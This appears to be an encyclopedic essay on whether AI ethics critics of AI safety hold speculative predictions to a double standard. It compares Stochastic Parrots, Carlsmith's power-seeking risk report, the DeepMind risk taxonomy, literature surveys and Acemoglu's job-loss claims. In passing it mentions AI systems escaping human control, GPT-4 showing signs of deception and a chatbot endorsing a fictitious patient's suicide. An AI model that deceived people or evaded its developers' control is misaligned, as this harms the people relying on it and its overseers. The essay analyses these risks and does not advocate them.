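# Predictions of future harm in AI ethics research and the charge of a double standard

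## The dispute and its terms

Researchers who study the harms of artificial intelligence often write about harms that have not happened yet. Two communities do much of this work. AI ethics researchers study the social effects of AI systems, including bias, accountability, labour and surveillance. AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems under control, and focus mostly on catastrophic outcomes. Ethics researchers have often criticised safety researchers for arguing from speculation. Some people on the safety side reply that ethics researchers also predict harms that nobody has observed, and that these predictions meet less scepticism. If this is true, the criticism rests on a double standard.

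Two publications from spring 2021 provide an example. In March, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* about ever larger language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. They wrote that training these models on huge amounts of web text risked "increasing power imbalances, and further reifying inequality". In April, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated about a 5% chance that AI systems beyond human control would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. A year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

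Neither outcome had occurred when the two warnings were written. Bender and colleagues were predicting what would follow from wider use of existing language models, whose biased output other researchers had already documented. Carlsmith was reasoning about systems that did not exist, from premises about commercial incentives and the difficulty of giving an AI system the right goals. Much of the dispute is about how much this difference matters.

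### The two communities

The boundary between the fields is loose. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), who places himself mostly on the safety side, considers the difference mainly one of emphasis. Safety work centres on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Ethics work centres on problems caused by present systems, such as discrimination, deepfakes, loss of privacy and energy use. Many authors call these "long-term" and "near-term" issues. Häggström wants to drop the labels because many experts now expect the systems that worry safety researchers to arrive within years. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue that "near-term" is also a poor label for bias and inequality, which will persist for the foreseeable future.

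The term "AI safety" has no settled meaning. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) documents a tendency to define the field by catastrophic harm, and contrasts this with a broader definition that includes accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences. The charge of speculation concerns the field as defined more narrowly.

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the dispute to one factual disagreement about how likely people are to build AI agents they cannot control. Safety researchers generally think this will become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers generally think the probability is negligible for the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to consider everyone's interests, including those of future generations, whereas ethics researchers tend to prioritize the people who already carry most of the burdens.

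These are generalisations, and many people do not fit them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers on the two subjects from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that about 83% of co-authorship links joined people from the same camp, but that 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. The second figure is generous, because the study sorted papers by keyword and counted an author as mixed if even one paper contained terms from both lists. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed camps. Some experts also decline to take a side. VentureBeat quoted a policy working group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton whose members agreed that present-day harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both warrant urgent attention.

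### The exchange of March 2023

The dispute reached a wide public in the spring of 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March. The open letter collected more than 30,000 signatures. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, or "risk loss of control of our civilization". They cited a dozen works in a note to support the statement that AI can pose profound risks. *Stochastic Parrots* is first in that alphabetical list, and Carlsmith's report is fourth.

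On 31 March, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded, published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), a critical reply to the letter that had cited the paper. The statement agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In a paragraph reprinted in Techdirt's *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking About What Could Go Wrong*, it contrasted "hypothetical risks" with "actual harms". It associated the hypothetical risks with longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to people who may live in the far future. It listed the actual harms as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands, and said the letter addressed none of them.

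That last claim was too strong. Propaganda and lost jobs are staple subjects of AI ethics and account for two of the letter's four questions, and watermarking is a remedy for synthetic media, which is on the authors' own list. These authors had also warned of future harm. A week before the letter appeared, Willison (2023) quoted their warning that applications built to mimic humans "bring risk of extreme harms" and their call for work to "block foreseeable harm". In *Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell*, Mitchell (2023), a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, acknowledged how hard such work is, comparing the attempt to foresee every harm from an AI system to catching fish in the sea with bare hands.

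Much of the criticism of the letter was about priorities rather than evidence. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), virtually all critics of the 2023 open letters on AI risk complained that the letters failed to deal adequately with current problems. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called it "a privilege" to ignore harms already under way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Distraction Argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from the harms of existing systems. A person can hold that view and still grant that the distant risk is real. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan came close to doing so. He dismissed the letter's questions as "nonsense" but also wrote, as Techdirt reported, that these were "valid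 long-term concerns" which others had used to divert attention from present harms.

Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected the two sides to accuse each other of distraction about equally. He is not a neutral observer, but the imbalance, if real, would help explain why the charge of a double standard is mostly made by the safety side against the ethics side.

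Bristow and colleagues record several forms of the complaint about evidence, including the objection that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence. Only a complaint of this kind can involve a double standard of evidence. The complaint that a topic takes up too much attention is separate, and pointing out that the person making it also makes predictions does not answer it.

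### Three meanings of "speculative"

Critics who call a prediction speculative may mean that nobody has yet observed the harm, that the harm is improbable, or that no observation could confirm or refute the prediction. A prediction can be speculative in one of these senses but not the others.

In the plainest sense, a speculative claim is a claim that a harm will or may occur, made before anyone has recorded an instance of it. The term is not a criticism in this sense, and researchers have made such claims openly. In *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) sorted 21 risks into "observed" risks, for which there was already evidence from language models, and "anticipated" risks, which had not yet appeared but which the researchers thought likely enough to merit attention, judging by experience with other language technologies. The observed risks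 included stereotyping. In one set of tests, GPT-3 likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. The anticipated risks included more convincing email scams, cheaper mass surveillance and unsafe reliance on chatbots that seem human. The team, most of them at DeepMind, expected more of the anticipated risks to be observed over time.

An observed harm is one with at least one documented instance. An observed risk in their sense does not always meet that standard, because some of their evidence consists of what models did in tests. In one test, medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and the chatbot answered that it thought so. *Stochastic Parrots* has a similar gap, treating bias in language models as well established but the harm from deploying them as potential. The safety literature has it too. Häggström cites two episodes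 in which GPT-4 showed signs of skill at deception, and describes both as isolated and relatively harmless. A fair comparison of the two literatures has to consider evidence of model behaviour separately from evidence of harm.

Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who described the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity as "very unlikely and speculative". A prediction can be speculative without being unlikely, so the two adjectives need separate support. Nobody had yet observed the scams on the 2022 list of anticipated risks, for example, but few readers would have called them unlikely. Some safety researchers do not base their case on a high probability of disaster. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Reuters that it was sensible to consider events that appear unlikely but would be devastating. A critic of that position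 has to show both that the risk is improbable and that a risk of that size and probability deserves no action.

Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to see his claims "falsified or confirmed", but his 5% forecast is hard to test because it is compatible with either outcome. If 2070 passes without a catastrophe, that will be the result he considered more likely. His intermediate premises are easier to check, such as the premise that it will become feasible to build AI systems that make plans and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. He admits that even these are imprecise. The 2021 warning about language models is also hard to test, because "reifying inequality" comes with no date or measure, and a reader has to supply both. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor use "speculative risk" still more narrowly, for a risk whose true level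 may be zero and where research could settle whether it is.

### What a double standard requires

An evidential standard is the amount and kind of evidence a claim must have before someone believes it or acts on it. A double standard exists when someone holds one claim to a stricter standard than a similar claim, and no relevant difference justifies doing so. Anyone who makes the charge must therefore show four things.

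The charge of a double standard holds only if the same person or group judged both claims. One ethics researcher's scorn for the pause letter and another's forecast about employment do not show a double standard. Some cases meet this condition. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, faulted the letter for its focus on "hypothetical and long-term risks". She also warned that the technology might put large numbers of creative workers out of work. A charge against AI ethics as a whole is much harder to establish, because it would have to identify a practice that the community shares.

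The charge of a double standard also holds only if the two kinds of claim rest on similar evidence. Defenders of AI ethics usually reply that its predictions extend a mechanism or trend that researchers have already documented, whereas predictions about uncontrollable AI depend on a chain of argument. If this is correct, a critic can consistently believe one kind of claim and doubt the other.

To establish a double standard, the accuser must show that the critic applied a stricter test to one claim, because different verdicts alone don't prove it. Suppose a critic accepts any claim whose support exceeds a threshold *t*, and that two claims have support *E*₁ and *E*₂. If *E*₁ > *t* > *E*₂, the critic accepts the first claim and rejects the second under a single standard, whereas a double standard would require two thresholds. Both cases end in one acceptance and one rejection, so the accuser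 has to examine the critic's reasons to tell them apart. The clearest sign would be a critic who dismisses one prediction solely because nobody has observed the harm but ignores the same fact about another. Myers West's remarks don't show this, since her stated objection was that the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

The last requirement is that nothing else about the claims justifies the stricter test. One possible justification is how much the proposed remedy demands. Bender and colleagues asked developers to document their training data and to weigh environmental effects before building larger models. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter asked a whole industry to stop for six months, under a government moratorium if necessary, and a reader could reasonably want more evidence before agreeing to that. The size of the possible harm,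 however, may justify a more lenient test. The letter includes a principle of this sort, that confidence that a system's effects will be positive must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". This puts the burden of proof on developers and requires less evidence from those who warn of harm.

Even a charge that meets all four conditions does not show that the critic should accept the prediction about loss of control. The critic could become consistent by relaxing the stricter standard, but also by tightening the looser one and rejecting both predictions. Carlsmith's estimate depends on his six premises, and nothing about the reasoning in *Stochastic Parrots* would make any of them more probable. However, if it was reasonable to take the 2021 warning about language models seriously before the harm had appeared, then the lack of an observed case is not enough by itself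 to dismiss a warning about loss of control. The critic needs a further reason to dismiss it, though the safety researcher must still provide evidence for it.

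## What AI ethics researchers predicted, and on what grounds

A charge of double standards needs two comparable claims, so it matters how much of the AI ethics literature is prediction and what support the researchers gave. *Stochastic Parrots* is a good place to start because the 2023 pause letter cited it as evidence of AI's risks. The University of Washington's announcement of the paper, *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (UW News, 2021), called it an exhaustive review of the literature. Bender and colleagues collected other researchers' findings about existing models and training data, without running experiments of their own, and then argued about what would follow if developers kept building larger models. Most of their warnings therefore combine a finding with an inference. The findings are generally well supported, but the support for the inferences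 ranges from a recorded case of harm to only a plausible mechanism.

### Warnings about larger language models

The warning about energy starts from estimates by Strubell and colleagues. They had calculated that training one translation model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They had also estimated that raising the quality of English-to-German translation by 0.1 points on a standard scale added about $150,000 in computing costs. Bender and colleagues argued that such costs would shut poorer research groups out of the field. They also cited research showing that climate change hurts marginalised communities first, and asked whether people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan should bear the environmental harm from English language models.

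The floods in Sudan had affected some 800,000 people, but the paper gives no evidence that language models contributed to them, and a few hundred tonnes of carbon dioxide is a negligible share of global emissions. The warning's prediction of harm depends on the models' energy use growing enormously, while its complaint about who is harmed and who benefits depends much less on forecasting.

The warning about bias has more evidence behind it. OpenAI had built the training data for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men. Another large dataset left out every web page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual. Bender and colleagues expected this filter to remove pornography but also many pages by and for gay and transgender people. Experiments had also found bias in the models.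 BERT, a widely used Google model, associated phrases about disabled people with negative words, and models like GPT-3 could produce toxic sentences from harmless prompts.

The evidence is thinner for the next step, which is harm to people. Bender and colleagues expected that people would publish text from these models, and that it would psychologically harm readers from stereotyped groups and make other readers more prejudiced. The published text would also enter the training data of later models, which would repeat the pattern. For the psychological effects, they argued by analogy from research on how people respond to slights and stereotypes in general, and gave no recorded case of a language model having these effects on a reader.

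"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" predicted "value-lock", in which a language model keeps reflecting the attitudes of the period when its training data was collected. Its example was the Black Lives Matter movement, which prompted Wikipedia editors to cover police shootings more fully and to revisit older incidents. A model trained before that change would keep producing the older account, and the paper doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough. The change on Wikipedia was documented, but the paper inferred the effect of language models on social movements only from how the models work.

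The main evidence about deliberate misuse was an experiment by the researchers McGuffie and Newhouse, who showed that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist and reported that each of their examples took no more than two attempts. Bender and colleagues inferred that extremists could fill recruitment forums with such text, easily giving potential recruits the impression of being among many like-minded people, and that some recruits might then commit violence. The experiment supports only the first step of this argument, that the model can write the text. Bender and colleagues named no extremist group that had used it. Their warning about privacy has a similar basis. Researchers had extracted personal information from a language model and found that larger models were more vulnerable to this attack, but Bender and colleagues reported no victim.

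The clearest recorded harm in the paper concerns misplaced trust. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had written "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, after machine translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues used the case to show the danger of taking fluent output at face value. They explained the mistake with a theory of communication in which readers automatically look for the intention behind a text, even when a program produced it and no intention exists. However, the case involved a short phrase from a translation system, and the paper was mainly about large models that write long passages. Bender and colleagues thought it "easy to imagine" that smoother writing over longer passages would hide the clues that might alert a reader to an error, which was plausible, but they had no case of this happening.

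The remaining warning was that the race to build larger language models would misdirect research. About 26% of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from three leading language-processing conferences since 2018 cited BERT, which indicates how much attention such models were getting. Some researchers had removed accidental clues from language tests and shown that models had been relying on them. Bender and colleagues added a theoretical argument that a model trained only on text learns the form of language but has no access to its meaning, so high test scores do not demonstrate understanding. Part of the warning was that other approaches would have achieved more. Even if all of this is right, it does not establish that counterfactual, and no recorded case could have supported it directly.

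In their conclusion, Bender and colleagues listed stereotyping, denigration, growth in extremist ideology and wrongful arrest together as "substantial harms" that readers might suffer. The list did not show that the evidence for wrongful arrest was an actual arrest, while the evidence for extremism was a laboratory test. They openly valued thinking ahead, however, and recommended "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out what might have caused the failure. This amounts to advising developers to speculate in an organised way before they become too committed to a project to change course.

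### Observed and anticipated risks

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) introduced the labels "observed" and "anticipated", which the DeepMind team kept in a shorter version of the taxonomy in 2022. The team included one of two standard notes under each of the 21 risks in the 2021 report. They described each observed risk as "a well-documented problem" that needed a mitigation strategy. For each anticipated risk, they wrote that researchers still had to establish how likely it was and under what circumstances it would be a significant concern.

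The table counts the labels in both versions.

| Risk area | Observed, 2021 | Anticipated, 2021 | Observed, 2022 | Anticipated, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards, such as privacy leaks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Malicious uses | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Human-computer interaction | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
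| Total | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Weidinger and colleagues again reported 21 risks in 2022, but that version's headings list only 20, because the team had merged some entries and split others.

By the team's own labels, about half of the risks were predictions. The team labelled every risk of discrimination or misinformation as observed in both versions. It labelled all four malicious uses as anticipated in 2021, and three of them still in 2022. Describing AI ethics as the study of documented problems therefore fits work on bias much better than work on fraud, malware or the effect of chatbots on their users.

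Some anticipated risks had precedents. In discussing fraud, Weidinger and colleagues noted that two academic publishers had withdrawn 120 computer-generated papers in 2014. In discussing disinformation, they noted that automated submissions had overwhelmed a 2017 public consultation on US internet regulation. Older, simpler programs had produced both the papers and the submissions. The team predicted that language models would make such abuses cheaper or harder to detect, but also reported a contrary view that hiring people to write disinformation would remain cheaper.

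The evidence for observed risks varied widely. One of the strongest cases in the 2021 report is Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot that disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Users brought a class-action lawsuit, and the company was later fined for collecting their data without consent. The report also labels as "observed" the risk that a model will lead users to act unethically or illegally. For that risk, it cited a test in which GPT-3 did barely better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of actions, but no case of a user acting unethically or illegally on a model's advice.

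Two risks also changed labels between 2021 and 2022. Unequal access to the benefits of language models went from observed to anticipated, and disinformation went from anticipated to observed. The main evidence about disinformation was much the same in both versions. A college student had used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached the top of Hacker News, a technology site, and few readers realised that a program had written it. Other studies had found machine-written fake news hard to detect. A change of definition probably explains disinformation's new label. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues called a risk anticipated if researchers still needed to look for "real-world manifestations". In 2022, they called a risk observed if it had "already been evidenced" in language models, and a successful demonstration can meet that definition.

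Weidinger and colleagues, a large team, presented their 2022 taxonomy at a leading AI ethics conference and treated unobserved harms as a proper subject of research. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that a claim needs a recorded case before anyone takes it seriously. An anticipated risk only had to be "sufficiently likely to merit attention" to make the list, and the team set no numerical threshold. A safety researcher could reasonably ask why the risk of losing control of AI systems should have to meet a stricter test. But the team also labelled its predictions as predictions and discussed them more briefly than its other claims. This is a good answer to the charge that the field presents forecasts as facts, at least for this taxonomy.

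Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depended on capabilities "several years in the future" and risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They referred readers to the literature on AI safety and existential risk for some of these. They presented the omissions as a limit on the report's scope and did not argue that the omitted risks were unreal. Their taxonomy also drew on AI safety research, so it is imperfect evidence of what AI ethics researchers in general would accept.

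### How much of the field deals with concrete cases

Surveys of published papers provide much broader evidence. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) analysed 526 of the 535 papers from 2018 to 2021 at the field's two main conferences, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Birhane also helped write both versions of the DeepMind taxonomy.

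The annotators read the abstract, introduction and closing sections of each paper and labelled it concrete or abstract. A concrete paper dealt with an existing application, particular groups or living people, or a specific social setting. An abstract paper discussed ideas such as fairness, harm and risk without that context, for example through universal principles, thought experiments or mathematical definitions. Two people independently labelled 91% of the papers. They agreed almost perfectly on this label, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

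Birhane and colleagues classed 272 papers, or 52%, as concrete. The share rose from 41% in 2018 to 59% in 2021 and was higher at FAccT (58%) than at AIES (48%). Separately, 40% of all the papers mentioned no effect of algorithms on any person or group, although this share fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021.

The other 48% of papers were not necessarily speculative, since a mathematical definition of fairness can be abstract without predicting anything. Many of the papers cited a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Birhane and colleagues complained that most of these papers used the case as data for testing fairness formulas and ignored the justice system around it. Conversely, a paper could count as "concrete" because it discussed an existing police tool and the people it affects, yet still consist largely of forecasts.

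In their survey, Birhane and colleagues criticised their own field for getting lost in abstraction while actual people suffered harm, and they made the same criticism of hypothetical questions about "threats from super-intelligence". They applied the same test to both kinds of work, so this was not a double standard. A safety researcher may still think it a bad test, because a danger can be real before it has any identifiable victims.

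*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) extends the comparison to AI safety. It covers 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 on AI safety, up to July 2025. It concludes that ethics research has long dealt with injustice and "tangible AI harms", while safety research has mostly tried to anticipate the risks of growing capabilities. Defenders of AI ethics often draw the same contrast, but the study supports it only indirectly. One of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk. These categories describe what a risk is about, such as algorithmic management of workers or AI agents that improve themselves, but not whether the harm has happened.

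A paper's subject is a poor guide to whether it documents harm or predicts it. A paper on emotional dependence on chatbots, one of the ethics categories, might do either. The safety categories include jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get round a model's safeguards, which anyone with access to a model can observe. Some differences in subject are still clear. Only the safety papers included attempts to imagine the world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities in all areas.

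Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how often each field discusses the other. They had a language model score nearly all of the papers and checked a sample themselves, including every paper in the rarer groups. Their scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's, but agreed substantially after they read its explanations and revised some of their own judgements. They classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged, meaning the paper did not seriously discuss the other field's positions. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other side, about 1.5% of the ethics papers and 0.3% of the safety papers. One of these ethics papers argued that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and another argued that talk of existential threats obscures present harms.

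The imbalance fits Häggström's impression that hostility comes mainly from the ethics side. The small numbers matter more for the charge of a double standard, because most AI ethics papers contain no judgment of AI safety that could be inconsistent with their own predictions. Researchers may say things in interviews and on social media that they leave out of conference papers, however, and the exchange of March 2023 took place almost entirely in such settings.

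Other classifications come close to the distinction between recorded and predicted harm. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) examines 791 measures that AI ethics researchers use to evaluate AI systems, and distinguishes the hazard behind each measure from the harm it might cause. If a lending model approves applicants from one group less often than others, the unequal output is the hazard and the denial of loans is the harm. A researcher can measure the hazard before any bank has used the model, when the harm is still a prediction. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorts 69,290 papers by subject, defines AI ethics as research on "understanding, measuring, preventing, or governing" the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups. This definition covers both harms that have occurred and harms that researchers hope to prevent. None of these four surveys coded whether the harm in each paper had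 already happened, so they don't show what proportion of the field's work is prediction.

### Four patterns of inference

AI ethics researchers arrived at their predictions in four main ways. Three are forms of extrapolation, inferring a future harm from a documented trend, mechanism or earlier case. In the fourth, researchers started with something a system can do and imagined how a person might abuse it.

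The simplest way to predict harm is to extend a current trend. In Bender and colleagues' list of models, BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion. They expected models to keep growing as long as larger ones performed better, and environmental harm to increase as a result. Other researchers can easily check whether models keep growing, but the amount of harm is harder to work out. Weidinger and colleagues noted that more efficient training might not reduce total energy use, because developers could use the savings to train even larger models.

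Other predictions applied a known mechanism to a new setting. In one experiment, people revealed more private information to a chatbot that seemed human than to one that seemed like a machine. Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to make chatbots more humanlike, which would give companies or criminals more opportunities to exploit what users disclosed. The strength of such an inference depends on how similar the two settings are, and the team had acknowledged in 2021 that researchers did not yet know whether findings from simpler customer-service chatbots would hold for more powerful systems.

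In a third group of predictions, researchers expected an earlier injustice to recur. Amazon tried to build a program to rank job applicants, but the program learned from the company's past hiring to mark down CVs containing the word "women", and Amazon eventually abandoned it. Weidinger and colleagues saw this and similar cases in medicine and criminal justice as grounds for thinking that unfair bias was "set to recur" in products built on language models unless developers took corrective action. Birhane and colleagues reasoned similarly from a longer history. They described how police in Kansas City began using a computer system in the 1960s that helped allocate officers based on local crime figures and the race of people under arrest, and how it increased the surveillance of Black residents. They found this unsurprising given how the authorities had used earlier technologies.

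Such precedents form an informal reference class, a set of similar past events from which someone could estimate a probability. Neither team made that estimate, which would have required counting the systems that turned out to be fair as well as the unfair ones. Researchers who study injustice have little reason to collect examples of fair systems. The precedents are therefore good evidence that the harm can occur, but weaker evidence of how often it will.

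Predictions of misuse start from what a model can do. OpenAI's researchers had built a coding assistant from GPT-3, and they suggested that such tools might make it cheaper to develop malware that changes its own features to escape detection. Weidinger and colleagues therefore listed help with cyberattacks as an anticipated risk, though they noted that the code still needed human intervention to run smoothly. Predicting harm from this capability also requires assuming that the tool will improve, that criminals will prefer it to their existing methods and that defenders will not keep pace. On disinformation, Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear whether anyone had enough incentive to switch to language models.

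Like much of AI safety research, predictions of misuse are based on what more capable systems could do. But they have better evidence of motive than predictions about loss of control, because criminals and propagandists already exist and clearly want to cause harm or profit from it. A researcher who predicts that an AI system will escape human control must also give reasons to think that the system would act against its developers' wishes.

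## The charge that critics of AI safety also speculate

Some people on the safety side reply that the critics who accuse them of speculation also speculate. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued this in detail twice. In 2021 he answered the economist Daron Acemoglu, and in 2025 he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very fast, answered Narayanan and Kapoor. None of these three critics is typical of AI ethics as a field, so a charge that holds against them may not hold against other researchers in the field.

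### Acemoglu's warning about jobs

In a Washington Post opinion article, *The AI we should fear is already here*, Acemoglu (2021) told readers to fear AI for "what it is now" rather than what it might become. He described lost jobs, surveillance by companies and governments, biased algorithms in criminal courts, and damage to democratic debate. He thought the effect on jobs might be the most ominous and gave it the most space. His main evidence was his own research with three other economists, which he said found that firms that increase their use of AI by 1% reduce their hiring by about 1%. He ended by telling readers to recognise the harm AI was doing "right now" and to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

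Parts of the article were forecasts. Acemoglu expected that many employers "will jump at any opportunity" to eliminate jobs, and that AI would probably give companies more power over workers. He thought the damage would last because AI was good enough to replace people at some tasks but not good enough to raise productivity much, so it would not create the new demand for labour that a better technology would.

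Alexander replied the same month on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*. His main objection was that present harm is no evidence against future harm. Climate change is already contributing to wildfires, for example, but that is no reason to stop worrying about famine in 2100. This answers the complaint about distraction, and it would work equally well if every harm in Acemoglu's article were beyond doubt.

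His other objection was that none of the article's links on employment supported its argument. The closest was the hiring study, whose abstract reported no detectable effect on overall employment. Alexander thought this "a uniquely bad match" for an article that told people to ignore speculative harms because real ones were visible, since anyone arguing that way should at least establish that the visible harms exist. He thought AI probably would cause unemployment "sometime soon" and supported discussing policies such as a universal basic income, but he objected that Acemoglu had presented a forecast as an observation.

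### What the vacancy study found

*AI and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2020) reported "no discernible relationship" between exposure to AI and the growth of employment or wages across occupations and industries. The published version, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), reports the same conclusion and gives the full study design.

The economists used nearly every job vacancy posted online in the United States in 2007 and from 2010 to 2018. Because they had no direct record of which workplaces used AI, they scored how well the jobs each workplace advertised in 2010–12 matched what AI could do. They used three existing indices of AI's abilities because the indices rest on different assumptions. They then examined whether workplaces with high scores later advertised more jobs for AI specialists and fewer other jobs. They left out the information and professional services sectors,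 which mainly supply AI to others.

On the first index, a workplace that was one standard deviation more exposed, roughly the difference between finance and mining, posted 15% more AI vacancies. Its other vacancies fell by about 14% relative to less exposed workplaces. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared workplaces within the same firm, this decline shrank to about 5% but remained statistically significant. Nearly all of it came after 2014, when hiring of AI specialists took off, which makes it more plausible that AI was the cause. The second index gave similar but less stable results, and the third showed no consistent decline.

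At the level of whole industries, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A one standard deviation increase in exposure predicted a fall in employment of about 0.05%. Acemoglu and colleagues also found no effect on employment in exposed occupations and concluded that there was none on wages, although one of their three wage estimates for 2010–18 shows slightly slower growth. They thought AI was still too small a part of the US labour market for its effects to show. Their industry data also stopped in 2016, before the last years of rapid adoption. The study therefore neither detected nor ruled out the damage that Acemoglu described.

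The published study also fits badly with the op-ed's claim that 1% more AI means about 1% less hiring. In a footnote, the economists estimated a decline of about 0.3%, and only for AI adoption that resulted from the kind of tasks a workplace did. In the simple correlation, workplaces that adopted more AI also hired more people, possibly because growing businesses do both. The op-ed came out before this version, so Acemoglu may have relied on an earlier estimate.

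Alexander was right that the study did not show a present unemployment problem. But his summary that there was no sign of one, "or perhaps only the weakest trace of a signal", understates the finding about individual workplaces, which was large on the first index. Acemoglu's forecast extended a mechanism for which he had some evidence, but he lacked evidence that it was already hurting workers as a group.

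Acemoglu was more careful in a working paper from the same year, *Harms of AI* (2021), where he wrote that there was "no conclusive evidence" that the harms of AI were "imminent or substantial". He thought it might still be useful to understand them before they became hard or impossible to reverse. Safety researchers say much the same about loss of control. Someone who accepts this argument for harm to workers and citizens needs a specific reason to reject it for superintelligence. Saying that harms to workers and citizens exist "right now" is not such a reason if the evidence for them is inconclusive.

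### Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of a speculative risk

The 2025 exchange was about a more careful use of the word "speculative". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI will change society gradually and under human control, as other powerful general-purpose technologies have. They used "catastrophic misalignment" to mean a catastrophe caused by an advanced AI system acting against the intentions of its developers or users, and they called it "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discussed.

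Every risk concerns the future, so they called a risk speculative if people are uncertain whether its true level is zero and further observation or research could settle the matter. Their example was the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected only imprecise measurements, so better measurements later resolved the uncertainty. They contrasted this with nuclear war. If an analyst puts that risk at 10% over the next decade, most of the uncertainty is about how events will unfold, and more observation now is unlikely to remove it.

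Two probabilities clarify the distinction, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't use them. Let *q* be the probability that a danger exists, and *r* the probability of disaster if it does. The overall probability of disaster is *q* × *r*. For the asteroid, *q* was 2% and *r* was 100%. For nuclear war, *q* is practically 100%, because the weapons and the hostile states exist, and *r* is the analyst's 10%. A risk is speculative if *q* might be zero and research could show that it is.

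Narayanan and Kapoor placed catastrophic misalignment with the asteroid because the case for it depends on assumptions that may be false. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources. They answered that nobody would give such power to a system that had not proved itself on less important tasks. A robot that broke traffic laws because its owner wanted paperclips "as quickly as possible" would not be given that power. They thought research could show whether the assumptions hold for the systems people actually build.

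The AI Futures Project called the distinction incoherent. It pointed out that skilled forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, a quarter of users who made a forecast put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of experienced forecasters once differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Anyone who knew the future would give either 0% or 100% for both nuclear war and an AI catastrophe. In both cases, an unknown fact could be decisive, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will behave like agents with their own goals.

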